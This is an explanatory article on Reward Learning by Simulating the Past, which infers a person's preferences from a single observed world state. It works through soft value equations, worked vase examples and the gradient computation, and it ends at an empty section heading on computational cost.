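# Simulating the past to infer rewards from a single observed world state

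## Background: learning what people want from what they do

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) estimates a person's preferences from a single look at a place where that person has been living or working. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, learns to maximize a numerical score, called a reward, that a designer specifies. RLSP addresses the problem that designers omit things that matter from the reward. For example, if a designer rewards a household robot only for standing at a purple door, the robot takes the shortest route, even if it has to go through a vase. The robot may predict that the vase will break, but its reward doesn't penalize breaking it.

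Longer instructions can still leave out things people care about. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), a plain-language account of the work, gives the example of a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves, with a bonus for speed. Such a robot has reason to track oil over clean furniture, knock over the wine cabinet in its hurry, and split one dish into several small ones. People forget to rule these things out because their rooms already satisfy the relevant preferences. A penalty on changing anything would prevent some of the damage, but it would also discourage changes that people want. A robot asked for coffee might buy a cup instead of making one, because making it has an "impact" on the water and the coffee maker.

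Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, proposed inferring the missing preferences from the state of the room. Alice, the person in their examples, has been walking about in the room for some time before the robot arrives. If she did not care about the vase, she would probably have knocked it over by now, and if she wanted it broken, she would certainly have broken it. An intact vase is therefore evidence that she wants it intact. The same reasoning can reveal tasks to do as well as damage to avoid. For example, a basket full of apples beside an apple tree suggests that somebody wants apples picked. The reasoning also explains the common intuition that a robot in doubt should do nothing, because most changes to a room that someone has arranged to their liking make it worse.

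The 2019 algorithm, RLSP, accounts for every possible past exactly, which restricts it to small grid worlds whose workings the robot already knows. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduced Deep RLSP, which keeps the idea and the model of the person but samples pasts with learned models, so it can be used with simulated robots.

### States, actions and rewards

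Both algorithms treat the world as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward and dynamics. The dynamics give the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′ after action a in state s. In the vase room, a state records where Alice stands and whether the vase is whole, and an action is a step in some direction. Under the dynamics, the vase breaks if she steps onto its square. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action, however Alice got there.

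A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy might include going around the vase with probability 0.9 when beside it. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results when someone follows a policy. For example, someone might start at the black door, step left onto the carpet, then step left again and end up beside the vase.

Most accounts number a trajectory forwards from s_0. RLSP counts towards zero instead, because its clock starts when someone switches the robot on. The single state that the robot sees at that moment is the observed state, s_0, and it is the last state of Alice's past. The start state, s_-T, is the one in which that past began. A past trajectory therefore runs

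s_-T, a_-T, …, s_-1, a_-1, s_0

and T is the horizon, the number of steps that the method assumes Alice took before the robot looked. (Shah and colleagues introduce the standard theory with forward numbering and switch to negative times afterwards, which can trip up a reader of the original.)

Features are numbers that describe a state. For the vase room they are the number of broken vases, whether Alice is standing on a carpet, and whether she is at each of the doors. Write f(s) for the list of features in state s and θ for a list of weights, one per feature. A reward that is linear in the features is their weighted sum:

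r(s) = θ·f(s)

With a weight of +1 on the purple door and −2 on broken vases, standing at the purple door in a room with one broken vase has a reward of −1. Summing the features over all the states of a trajectory gives its feature counts, and the total reward is the weights, θ, times those counts. A vase that lies broken for ten steps therefore lowers the total reward ten times as much as one that breaks at the last step. The designer's specified reward gives broken vases a weight of zero, whereas Alice's own reward gives them a negative weight, and RLSP is a way of estimating θ.

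### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward that would explain demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of a person doing something. Ng and Russell first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust, described in their *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

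However, the problem has no unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Doubling a reward doesn't change the best policy. Neither does reward shaping, which adds h(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where h is any function of the state. Along a trajectory these additions cancel except at the two ends, so they don't change which route is best if there is no discounting and the end state is fixed. Standard versions of the construction also handle discounting and varying end states. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a more troublesome ambiguity, in which two rewards can match on everything the demonstrator did but differ on states the demonstrator never entered. If Alice never goes near the vase, her route is consistent with almost any weight on vases.

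How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can do nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's reward, without recovering that reward. With a linear reward, any policy that matches the expert's expected feature counts earns the same expected total, whatever θ is. This is enough for imitation, but a robot doing a different job in Alice's room must also know what she would think of states that her own errands never produced. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for the standard models of behaviour the ambiguity is harmless if the learned reward is used in the environment where it was learned, but that this guarantee does not extend to new environments.

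### A person who usually chooses well

To get from actions to a reward, the method also needs an assumption about how people act on their preferences. Perfect optimality is a poor one. People make mistakes, and a single clumsy step would rule out every reward under which that step was not the best available. RLSP assumes instead that Alice is Boltzmann-rational: the probability that she takes an action rises exponentially with its value, so that better actions are likelier but not certain. If Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect from taking action a in state s and carrying on from there, then

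π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a))

Suppose that cutting across the vase's square is worth 5 to Alice if she does not care about the vase, and that going round is worth 4. The formula then has her cut across 73% of the time. If she does care, and the broken vase lowers the value of cutting across to 2, she goes round 88% of the time, up from 27%. She is thus about three times as likely to go round if she cares about the vase as if she does not. Inverse reinforcement learning of this kind works by accumulating such ratios from the choices it observes.

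The size of the weights now matters too. A gap of ten units between two actions would make the better one almost certain to be chosen, while a gap of a tenth of a unit leaves the choice close to a coin toss. Many versions of the model include a separate number for how reliably the person chooses. Shah and colleagues leave it out, so the overall scale of θ also captures that reliability.

One argument for using an exponential rather than another increasing function goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce in 1959, and Pitis (2026) builds on it in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*. The assumption is that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, not on what other actions are available. With three actions, the odds of the first against the second, multiplied by the odds of the second against the third, must equal the odds of the first against the third.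 Adding value differences must therefore multiply the odds, and the exponential is the only increasing function with this property.

The assumption fails when actions resemble one another. Suppose Alice has one way round the vase and one way across it, both equally good. The formula has her take each half the time. If she gains a second way round that is practically the same as the first, the formula has her go round two times in three, although nothing she could care about has changed. Pitis accepts this limitation and recommends the rule as a principle for designing agents, not as a description of people. It is certainly too simple to describe people, since Skalse and Abate note that human behaviour differs observably from data generated with such models. However, the rule gives no sequence of possible actions a probability of zero, so one odd step cannot wreck the inference.

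### The soft value equations

It remains to say what Q is. A perfectly rational person would work out the value of an action on the assumption that all their later choices will be the best ones. The model behind RLSP, which comes from Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, has the person's later choices follow the same noisy rule as the present one. For times t from −T to 0 the equations are:

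π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

Q_t(s, a) = θ·f(s) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′)

V_t(s) = ln Σ_a exp(Q_t(s, a))

V_1(s) = 0

The first line is the Boltzmann rule again, with V_t(s) as the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the second, θ·f(s) is the reward for being in the present state, and the sum is the average value of the states the action might lead to. The third line defines the "soft" value of a state by combining the values of all the actions open to Alice there. Under the last line, nothing after time 0 counts. The computation starts at time 0 and works back one step at a time. At time 0 every action has the same Q, the reward of the present state, so the model treats all of Alice's possible final actions as equally likely. One step earlier, the Q values begin to differ according to where the actions lead.

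If the third line used a plain maximum over actions, the recursion would be value iteration, the textbook method for finding an optimal policy. The soft version comes close to the maximum when one action is far better than the rest. A state with two actions worth 5 and 1 has a soft value of 5.02. If both actions are worth 5, the soft value is 5.69, which is more than either action is worth. The soft value exceeds the average value of Alice's choices by the entropy of her policy in that state, which measures how evenly she spreads her choices. Pitis interprets this entropy as the value of having options.

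Real people may not value options in this way. Rawat and Rust remark that, from an economist's point of view, it is unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of their own behaviour. But economists had derived equivalent equations in a different way. In their version, a person always picks the best action, and which action is best depends partly on momentary reasons that the observer cannot see. If the values of these hidden reasons follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look random to the observer and obey the soft equations. So Alice may have gone the long way round to look out of the window, rather than by mistake.

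In the RLSP papers, "Boltzmann-rational" always means the soft version. Skalse and Abate instead reserve the term for a person who applies the exponential rule to the ordinary, optimal Q, and they treat the soft version as a separate model. They illustrate the difference with a choice between a direct train and a slightly faster journey with several connections. Someone who may make a mistake later has a reason to take the direct train, and the soft values roughly capture that reason.

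### Maximum causal entropy

Ziebart and colleagues started from the ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, not from a theory of human error. Usually no optimal policy reproduces a real person's feature counts exactly, but many stochastic policies do. From these, they choose the policy with the highest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond what the demonstrations require. They proved that this policy has the form given by the soft equations, with the reward weights θ as the multipliers that enforce the match in feature counts.

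Causal entropy measures the entropy of each action given only the states and actions up to that moment, because Alice cannot know how a gamble will turn out before she makes it. Gleave and Toyer explain that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories instead counts randomness in the world as part of the person's behaviour, which biases the model towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes.

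Fitting the model to demonstrations means finding the θ that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. Starting from a guess at θ, the procedure solves the soft equations backwards in time for the policy, then runs that policy forwards to find its expected feature counts. It then shifts θ in proportion to the demonstrator's counts minus the model's. For example, if the modelled Alice breaks more vases than the real one did, the weight on broken vases goes down. These steps repeat until the counts agree.

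Ziebart and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated helicopter, using five deliberately imperfect demonstrations of a pilot trying to hover, each 100 time steps long. An earlier method, which looks for a cost function that makes the demonstrations optimal, produced a poor controller because no cost function made these flights optimal. The controller based on the maximum causal entropy model did at least as well as the demonstrations under the true cost function, and often better.

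These methods all require watching someone act. The helicopter experiment supplied 500 time steps of states and actions, but a robot that Alice has just switched on has only the state s_0 and no record of how the room came to be that way. Shah and colleagues kept the soft equations as their model of Alice and asked how probable each θ makes s_0.

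## The probability of a single observed state

Alice could have reached the observed state in many ways, and the probability of that state is the total probability of all of them:

p(s_0 | θ) = Σ p(s_-T, a_-T, …, s_-1, a_-1, s_0 | θ)

The sum runs over every past trajectory that ends in s_0. The probability of any one past is a product:

p(s_-T) × Π_t π_t(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), for t from −T to −1

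The factor p(s_-T) is the probability that Alice's past began in that start state. If the robot knows the start state, the factor is 1 for that state and 0 for all others; if not, it spreads over the candidates. The policy π_t comes from the soft value equations, and P is the dynamics. Any past in which a broken vase mends itself contains a step that the dynamics rule out, so it adds nothing to the sum. Only the policy depends on θ. The start state and the dynamics matter all the same, because they settle which pasts could have led to s_0. (Shah and colleagues also include Alice's action at time 0, but she takes it after reaching s_0, so its probabilities add up to one and it drops out.)

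The robot didn't see which past happened, but exactly one did, so it adds the probabilities of all the possible pasts. It could instead treat the most likely past as a demonstration, but it would then be relying on steps it had guessed. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Summary Data*, had already derived a likelihood of this kind for any summary of a person's path, such as the duration of a commute. A final state is one such summary.

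As a function of θ, p(s_0 | θ) is a likelihood. It is not the probability that Alice has the weights θ, and its values for different θ need not add up to one. In a room with many objects, any exact arrangement is very improbable whatever Alice wants, so only the ratios between different θ matter. Bayes' rule combines them with a prior p(θ), which expresses what the robot believed before it looked:

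p(θ | s_0) ∝ p(s_0 | θ) p(θ)

### Two trips past a vase

In an example small enough to work by hand, a vase starts intact and Alice makes two trips across the room. On each trip she takes one of two equally long routes, one of which breaks the vase. Each trip is a single action, so T = 2. The only feature is whether the vase is broken, counted after each trip, and its weight is θ. The robot then arrives and finds the vase intact.

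The dynamics here are deterministic, which simplifies the calculation. Gleave and Toyer prove that with such dynamics and a known start state, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Each step multiplies the probability by exp(θ·f(s_t) + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − V_t(s_t)), and the next step subtracts the soft value V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) that this step adds. After these values cancel, the exponent contains only the total reward and a constant that is the same for every past. Any penalty for walking also cancels, because the routes are equally long.

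If Alice breaks the vase on her first trip, it counts as broken after both trips, whichever way she goes on the second. If she breaks it on her second trip, it counts once. The four pasts therefore have these weights and probabilities:

| First trip, second trip | Broken count | Weight | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safe | 0 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| safe, breaking | 1 | e^θ | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
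| breaking, safe | 2 | e^2θ | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| breaking, breaking | 2 | e^2θ | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Only "safe, safe" leaves the vase intact, so the sum over pasts has a single term:

p(intact | θ) = 1 / (1 + e^θ + 2e^2θ)

The probability of the observed state is 0.25 if Alice is indifferent (θ = 0), 0.61 if she mildly wants the vase whole (θ = −1), and 0.05 if she mildly wants it broken (θ = +1). If the robot initially considers these three values equally likely, it can divide each likelihood by their total, 0.91, to get posterior probabilities of about 0.27 for indifference, 0.67 for wanting the vase whole, and 0.06 for wanting it broken. This single observation doubles the probability that Alice wants the vase whole, from one third to two thirds.

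The soft value equations give the same answer step by step. At θ = −1, Alice takes the safe route with probability 0.83 on her first trip and 0.73 on her second, and the product is 0.61. She is more careful on the first trip because a vase broken then is penalized twice.

If the robot had found a broken vase, it would have had to add the weights of three pasts, which total e^θ + 2e^2θ. The likelihood of a broken vase is 0.75 if Alice is indifferent, 0.39 if she wants the vase whole and 0.95 if she wants it broken, and the corresponding posteriors are 0.36, 0.19 and 0.45. A broken vase is therefore weaker evidence that Alice wants it broken than an intact one is that she wants it whole, because an indifferent Alice would often break the vase and seldom leave it intact.

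The shortcut fails when outcomes depend on chance. If Alice makes one trip, the risky route breaks the vase only half the time, and she cares a lot about the vase (θ = −10), the soft value equations have her weigh the average outcome of the risky route and avoid it more than 99% of the time. Multiplying the exponential of each trajectory's reward by the probability of its chance events instead gives weights of 1 for the safe route, 0.5 for taking the risky route without breaking the vase, and almost 0 for taking it and breaking the vase. With these weights, Alice takes the risky route a third of the time and the vase almost always survives, as if she could control chance. Gleave and Toyer warn about this bias towards risky actions, which the product of policy and dynamics at the start of this section avoids.

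### Flat likelihoods

If Alice also crosses a carpet on both routes, with an unknown reward w per crossing, every past gains 2w in total reward and every weight in the table is multiplied by e^(2w). This factor cancels when the weights are turned into probabilities, so the likelihood is the same for every w, whether Alice loves the carpet or hates it. By Bayes' rule, the robot's posterior over w therefore equals its prior.

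Something similar holds for changes that happen without Alice. Shah and Krasheninnikov give the example of a vase. Keeping it intact takes effort and so happens under few reward functions, but it gathers dust under most of them. The dust therefore doesn't need to be explained by what Alice wants.

The position of the carpet matters, however. If it lies only on the safe route, an Alice who likes carpets (w = 1) but is indifferent to the vase leaves the vase intact with probability 0.53, compared with 0.61 for an Alice who cares about the vase but is indifferent to carpets. The intact vase is then evidence for both explanations and gives the robot little basis for choosing between them. The likelihood depends on all the weights together, and it can change sharply along some combinations of them and barely change along others.

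The likelihood is also flat when the vase is on a shelf Alice could never reach, this time because no past breaks it, so p(intact | θ) = 1 for every θ. More often, a vase is reachable but out of the way. Suppose the breaking route is a long detour that reduces Alice's reward by an extra 3 units per trip. An indifferent Alice then leaves the vase intact with probability 0.91 and a caring one with probability 0.98. This makes the caring Alice only 1.07 times as likely as the indifferent one to leave the vase intact, down from 2.4 times without the detour. Shah and Krasheninnikov explain one of their algorithm's failures in this way, saying that the pasts that reach a distant vase are all so long that they contribute little to the likelihood.

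If the likelihood is flat and the prior is centred on zero, the best estimate of the weight is zero, which is also the weight that an indifferent Alice would have. A robot that acts on this estimate will break the distant vase whenever that is convenient, even though it has no evidence that Alice is indifferent.

### Longer pasts and the need for a prior

Evidence from the vase grows with the number of chances that Alice had to break it. If she is indifferent, each trip is a coin toss, and the vase survives T trips with probability 2^-T. After ten trips that is about one in a thousand. For other weights, counting the pasts by when the vase first breaks gives

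p(intact | θ) = 1 / (1 + Σ_k 2^(k−1) e^kθ), for k from 1 to T

where k is the number of trips after which the vase counts as broken. At θ = −1 this falls only from 0.61 after two trips to 0.43 after ten. The intact vase now favours a caring Alice over an indifferent one by about 440 to 1, up from 2.4 to 1. These figures depend on T, which the robot assumes rather than observes, so a wrong horizon distorts the strength of the evidence.

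In the soft model, as T grows, the probability of an intact vase settles at 0.42 for θ = −1, but goes to zero for any weight weaker than −ln 2, or about −0.69. This is because Alice can take either route freely once the vase is broken, and the model adds ln 2 per trip to the value of being in that state. A modelled Alice whose dislike of broken vases is weaker than that will eventually break the vase. A vase that survived hundreds of trips would therefore be evidence of a fairly strong preference under this model, partly because the model assigns value to open options.

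The intact vase also sets no upper limit on how much Alice might care. Its likelihood is 0.61 at θ = −1, 0.95 at θ = −3 and 0.99995 at θ = −10. The likelihood keeps rising towards 1 as θ falls but never reaches it, so no finite θ maximises it. An intact vase is therefore good evidence against indifference, but little evidence about whether Alice's preference is firm or overwhelming. With mixed evidence, the likelihood can peak at a finite θ. If Alice had made two trips past each of two such vases and left one intact and one broken, the peak would be at θ = −0.69.

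With a single intact vase, only the prior keeps the estimate finite. Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian prior, which makes large weights in either direction increasingly improbable, and look for the weights with the highest posterior probability. In the two-trip example, a Gaussian centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 gives a best estimate of θ = −0.73. A standard deviation of 3 gives −1.87, and one of 10 gives −3.45. The estimate is negative because the vase is intact, but its size depends largely on the prior. That size matters when the robot has to weigh the vase against something else, such as the time it would save by going straight across.

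A single best estimate also doesn't show how uncertain the robot should be. In an appendix, Shah and colleagues describe a way to approximate the whole posterior by sampling. The procedure proposes a small random change to θ, solves the soft value equations again, and computes the likelihood times the prior for the new weights. It accepts the change if this product rises, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old. The distribution of accepted weights, each counted for as long as the procedure stays there, gradually approaches the posterior. In initial experiments this was slower and noisier than gradient ascent on the likelihood, so they did not test it further. They suggest that a robot with the full posterior could act cautiously where a weight is uncertain, or ask Alice about it. It could then distinguish a carpet it knows nothing about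 from one it has good reason to think she doesn't mind.

### Choosing among end states

The likelihood above treats the state of the room as a by-product of many small choices. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose treating it as one choice. Their formalism is meant to cover everything a person does that might reveal a reward. It consists of a set of options, which may be implicit, and a "grounding" that maps each option to a trajectory or a distribution over trajectories. The person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × average reward of its trajectories), where β measures how reliably they choose. For example, someone who switches off a robot has implicitly chosen between switching it off, which maps to the robot staying where it is, and leaving it on, which maps to the robot carrying on with its plan.

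For the observed state, the options are all the states in which the room could have ended up. The grounding of each state is a uniform distribution over the pasts that lead to it. In the vase example, the intact state has one past, with a total reward of 0. The broken state has three, with total rewards of θ, 2θ and 2θ, so their average is 5θ/3. With β = 1, this gives

p(intact | θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(5θ/3))

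which is 0.50 at θ = 0, 0.84 at θ = −1 and 0.16 at θ = +1. Both of the first two figures are higher than in RLSP, where they are 0.25 and 0.61, but the evidence is weaker. A caring Alice is now only 1.7 times as likely as an indifferent one to leave the vase intact. With equal priors, the posteriors are 0.33 for indifference, 0.56 for wanting the vase whole and 0.11 for wanting it broken. Indifference is exactly as probable as it was before the robot looked.

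The difference arises because the alternative ignores how many pasts lead to each state. An indifferent Alice has three ways to end up with a broken vase and one way to keep it whole, but the alternative averages the rewards of the pasts leading to each state, so the two states look equally likely. Multiplying the exponential for the broken state by three to account for the number of pasts lowers the figure at θ = −1 from 0.84 to 0.64, close to RLSP's 0.61. The remaining gap arises because RLSP takes the exponential of each past's reward before adding, whereas the alternative averages the rewards first.

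Jeon and colleagues note that their version moves the sum over trajectories into the exponent, and that the two versions would be equivalent only if a linear rule replaced the Boltzmann one. With their uniform average, the two would differ in this example even under a linear rule. If every past had the same reward, a linear rule would give the intact vase a probability of one in four when applied to pasts and one in two when applied to averages.

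The gap grows with the length of the past. If an indifferent Alice chooses between two end states, the vase is intact half the time, however many trips she makes. Since no probability exceeds 1, an intact vase is at most twice as likely with a caring Alice as with an indifferent one. In RLSP, it was 440 times as likely after ten trips. Choosing between end states therefore loses most of the original intuition that an indifferent person would have broken the vase by now.

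The alternative also relies on counting, but it counts end states instead. If the robot distinguishes a vase in two pieces from a vase in many pieces, an indifferent Alice has three end states to choose from, and the probability of an intact vase drops from a half to a third. This particular change does not affect RLSP, because the dynamics determine how a vase shatters, and the probabilities of the different kinds of breakage add up to the same total as before.

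The formalism has been more influential for feedback people give on purpose. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, use it to describe six kinds: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions and preferences between descriptions. They leave out the observed state because they cover only explicit feedback.

### Whether the number of pasts should count

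RLSP's counting inherits a weakness from the Boltzmann rule, which treats an option as more likely when it has near-duplicates. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether people behave this way by showing participants a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group chose between a left route and a right route of equal length, and 47.5% went left. Another group chose between the same left route and three similar routes on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann rule predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did.

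The paper's own model, LESS, divides the weight of each trajectory by a measure of how many others resemble it. It predicted no drop from 47.5%. The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. The second group had only 37 people, so the extra routes may have had some effect, but a much smaller one than the Boltzmann rule implies.

What is counted therefore matters for RLSP. Suppose the breaking route in the vase room is divided into three adjacent lanes. An indifferent Alice now takes the safe route one time in four, and the vase survives two trips with probability 1/16 instead of 1/4. For a caring Alice (θ = −1), the probability falls from 0.61 to 0.27. The intact vase now favours the caring Alice by 4.3 to 1 instead of 2.4 to 1, although only the way the grid is drawn has changed. The experiment by Bobu and colleagues suggests that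 real people would mostly treat the three lanes as one route, in which case the extra evidence is spurious.

Counting separate trips is much easier to defend. An indifferent Alice who decides afresh each time gets a new chance to break the vase on every trip. LESS would go wrong here if applied to whole pasts. In its simplest form it merges trajectories with identical features, so it would treat "breaking, safe" and "breaking, breaking" as one option and give an indifferent Alice a one-in-three chance of leaving the vase intact after two trips, and one in eleven after ten. Those figures would be reasonable if she had chosen a whole plan on the first day. If she decides on each trip, the right figures are one in four and one in 1,024, provided she herself would regard the two routes as different.

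## Computing the inference exactly in small worlds

RLSP looks for the most probable weights by gradient ascent. The gradient of ln p(s_0 | θ) has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the log-likelihood rises as that weight increases. As when fitting the model to demonstrations, the algorithm moves each weight a small step in proportion to its entry and repeats. (The logarithm peaks at the same θ as the likelihood and is easier to differentiate.)

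Shah and Krasheninnikov introduce the algorithm through a procedure that would take far too long to run: apply inverse reinforcement learning to every past that could have led to the observed state, then combine the results, giving more weight to likelier pasts. The gradient turns out to have exactly this form. Writing τ for a past trajectory that ends in s_0, and leaving out θ for readability:

∇ ln p(s_0) = ∇p(s_0) / p(s_0) = Σ_τ ∇p(τ) / p(s_0) = Σ_τ [p(τ) / p(s_0)] ∇ ln p(τ)

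The last step uses the rule that the derivative of log f is the derivative of f divided by f. The fraction in brackets is p(τ | s_0, θ), the probability that Alice took past τ, given that she ended up in s_0 and has the weights θ. The gradient for the observed state is therefore the average of the gradients for the individual pasts, weighted by these probabilities. The probabilities depend on θ, so the algorithm recomputes them after every update to θ.

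### The gradient for a single past

The policy is the only factor in the probability of a past that depends on the weights θ, and its logarithm is Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s). The remaining step is to find how Q and V change with θ.

V_t(s) is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Its derivative is the average of the derivatives of the Q values, with each action weighted by Alice's probability of choosing it. Each Q value consists of the reward of the present state, whose derivative is f(s), and the expected soft value of the next state. Applying the rule at each step up to time 0 gives

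∇V_t(s) = F_t(s)

where F_t(s) stands for the feature counts that Alice can expect from time t to time 0 if she is in state s at time t and follows her policy. If she expects to spend three more steps on carpets, for instance, raising the carpet weight by 0.01 raises the value of her position by about 0.03.

The contribution of a single action to the gradient is then

g_t(s, a) = f(s) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) F_{t+1}(s′) − F_t(s)

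This is the feature count that Alice can expect after choosing action a, minus what she could expect before choosing. An action that leads to more broken vases than her average choice has a positive g for broken vases, and therefore counts as evidence that she likes them. The action at time 0 contributes nothing, since no later state depends on it. Adding up the contributions of all the earlier actions gives the exact gradient for the past:

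∇ ln p(τ) = Σ_t g_t(s_t, a_t), for t from −T to −1

### Outcomes that Alice could not foresee

Shah and colleagues rearrange this sum to compare it with the usual gradient in inverse reinforcement learning, which is the demonstrator's feature counts minus the model's:

∇ ln p(τ) = Σ_t f(s_t) − F_-T(s_-T) + Σ_t [Σ_s′ P(s′ | s_t, a_t) F_{t+1}(s′) − F_{t+1}(s_{t+1})]

The first sum runs from −T to 0 and the second from −T to −1. The first two terms are the feature counts of this past minus those that the modelled Alice would expect from the same start state. The second sum corrects for chance. At each step, it adds the feature counts Alice could expect from her action and subtracts those she could expect once she saw the result.

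If the dynamics are deterministic, each action has only one possible result, so the correction is zero at every step. If the dynamics are random, the correction averages out over many demonstrations because outcomes occur in the proportions that the dynamics predict, which is why Ziebart and colleagues could use the simpler gradient. Gleave and Toyer point out that the standard derivation relies on this averaging, and that a finite set of demonstrations satisfies it only approximately. Shah and colleagues derived the exact gradient because a robot that has seen a single state has no large sample to average over.

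The correction can change the answer considerably. Suppose Alice makes one trip past an intact vase, by either a safe route or a risky one that breaks it half the time, and the robot finds it intact. At θ = 0 she takes each route with probability 0.5, so the expected number of broken vases is 0.25. Two pasts are consistent with the intact vase:

| Past | Probability given the intact vase | Count minus expected count | Correction | Exact gradient |
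|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe route | 2/3 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| risky route, vase survives | 1/3 | −0.25 | +0.50 | +0.25 |

If Alice took the risky route, the vase survived by luck, and her choice suggests that she didn't much mind losing it. The exact gradient for that past is therefore positive. Without the correction, the risky route would count as evidence that she cared about the vase, just like the safe route. The weighted average is −0.083 with the correction and −0.25 without it. With a standard normal prior on θ, the best estimate is −0.08 with the correction and −0.24 without it.

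Lindner and colleagues leave the correction out of Deep RLSP on the grounds that it is zero in expectation and takes a lot of computation. It averages to zero over everything that could have happened after Alice's choice, but the inference averages only over the pasts that end in s_0. If the vase is intact in s_0, those pasts include only the gambles that went well. Dropping the term can therefore bias the estimate unless the world is deterministic.

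### Five steps instead of a list of pasts

The average over pasts still has to be computed without going through them one by one. RLSP does this by dynamic programming, which breaks a large sum into steps and stores the intermediate results. In a dissertation on the method, Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, compares the computation to value iteration. For each new θ it proceeds as follows:

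1. Solve the soft value equations backwards from time 0 to time −T, and store the policy π_t(a | s) for every time, state and action.
2. Compute the expected feature counts backwards. Start with F_0(s) = f(s), then use F_t(s) = f(s) + Σ_a π_t(a | s) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) F_{t+1}(s′). Store them for every time and state.
3. Compute forwards the probability p(s_t) that Alice is in each state at each time. Start from the given p(s_-T), then use p(s_{t+1}) = Σ p(s_t) π_t(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t), summing over all states s_t and actions a_t.
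4. Compute an accumulator G_t forwards. Start with G_-T = 0 for every state, then use G_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) = Σ P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) π_t(a_t | s_t) [p(s_t) g_t(s_t, a_t) + G_t(s_t)], with the same sum.
5. Divide: the gradient is G_0(s_0) / p(s_0).

The accumulator G_t(s) is a sum over all paths that reach state s at time t, where each term is the path's probability times the gradient collected along it. Because the future in a Markov decision process depends only on the present state, paths that reach the same state at the same time can be merged, and the algorithm needs only this sum and p(s_t) to extend them all by one step.

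G_t(s) is also the derivative of p(s_t) with respect to θ, since differentiating the formula in step 3 produces the formula in step 4. The division at the end is needed because the derivative of ln p(s_0) is the derivative of p(s_0) divided by p(s_0). To check an implementation, one can confirm that the values of G over all states at a given time add up to zero, as they must because the probabilities of those states add up to one whatever θ is.

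### The two-trip vase again

In the example from the previous section, Alice makes two trips, each by a safe route or one that breaks the vase. There are two states, intact and broken, and at θ = 0 she takes each route half the time. The sweeps produce these values:

| Time | State | F_t | p(s_t) | G_t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | intact | 1.25 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | intact | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.375 |
| −1 | broken | 2 | 0.5 | +0.375 |
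| 0 | intact | 0 | 0.25 | −0.3125 |
| 0 | broken | 1 | 0.75 | +0.3125 |

The F column is filled in from the bottom. A vase that is intact after the first trip has an even chance of being broken on the second, so F is 0.5. One already broken counts after both trips, so F is 2. At the start, Alice expects the average of the two, 1.25.

The other two columns are computed from the top down. Taking the safe route first lowers the expected count from 1.25 to 0.5, so g is −0.75. She does this with probability 0.5, so G is −0.375 for the intact state. Taking the safe route again lowers the expected count from 0.5 to 0, so g is −0.5, and G becomes 0.5 × (0.5 × (−0.5) − 0.375) = −0.3125. Dividing by the probability of an intact vase, 0.25, gives a gradient of −1.25.

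This agrees with the gradient for the only consistent past, which has a broken-vase count of 0 where the modelled Alice expects 1.25. It also agrees with the formula for the likelihood, p(intact | θ) = 1 / (1 + e^θ + 2e^2θ). The derivative of its logarithm is

−(e^θ + 4e^2θ) / (1 + e^θ + 2e^2θ)

which is −5/4 at θ = 0.

The same table gives the corresponding value for a broken vase, which is 0.3125 / 0.75, or about 0.42. Three pasts are consistent with what the robot sees, all equally likely at θ = 0, with counts of 1, 2 and 2. The average count is 1.67, which exceeds the expected 1.25 by 0.42. A broken vase therefore pushes the weight up only a third as strongly as an intact one pushes it down.

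If the start state is unknown, only the values of p(s_-T) in step 3 change. If the vase had a 50% chance of being broken before Alice's first trip, the gradient for a broken vase drops from 0.42 to 0.18, because she may not have broken it. The gradient for an intact vase stays at −1.25, because a vase that started out broken could not be intact now.

### What the computation costs

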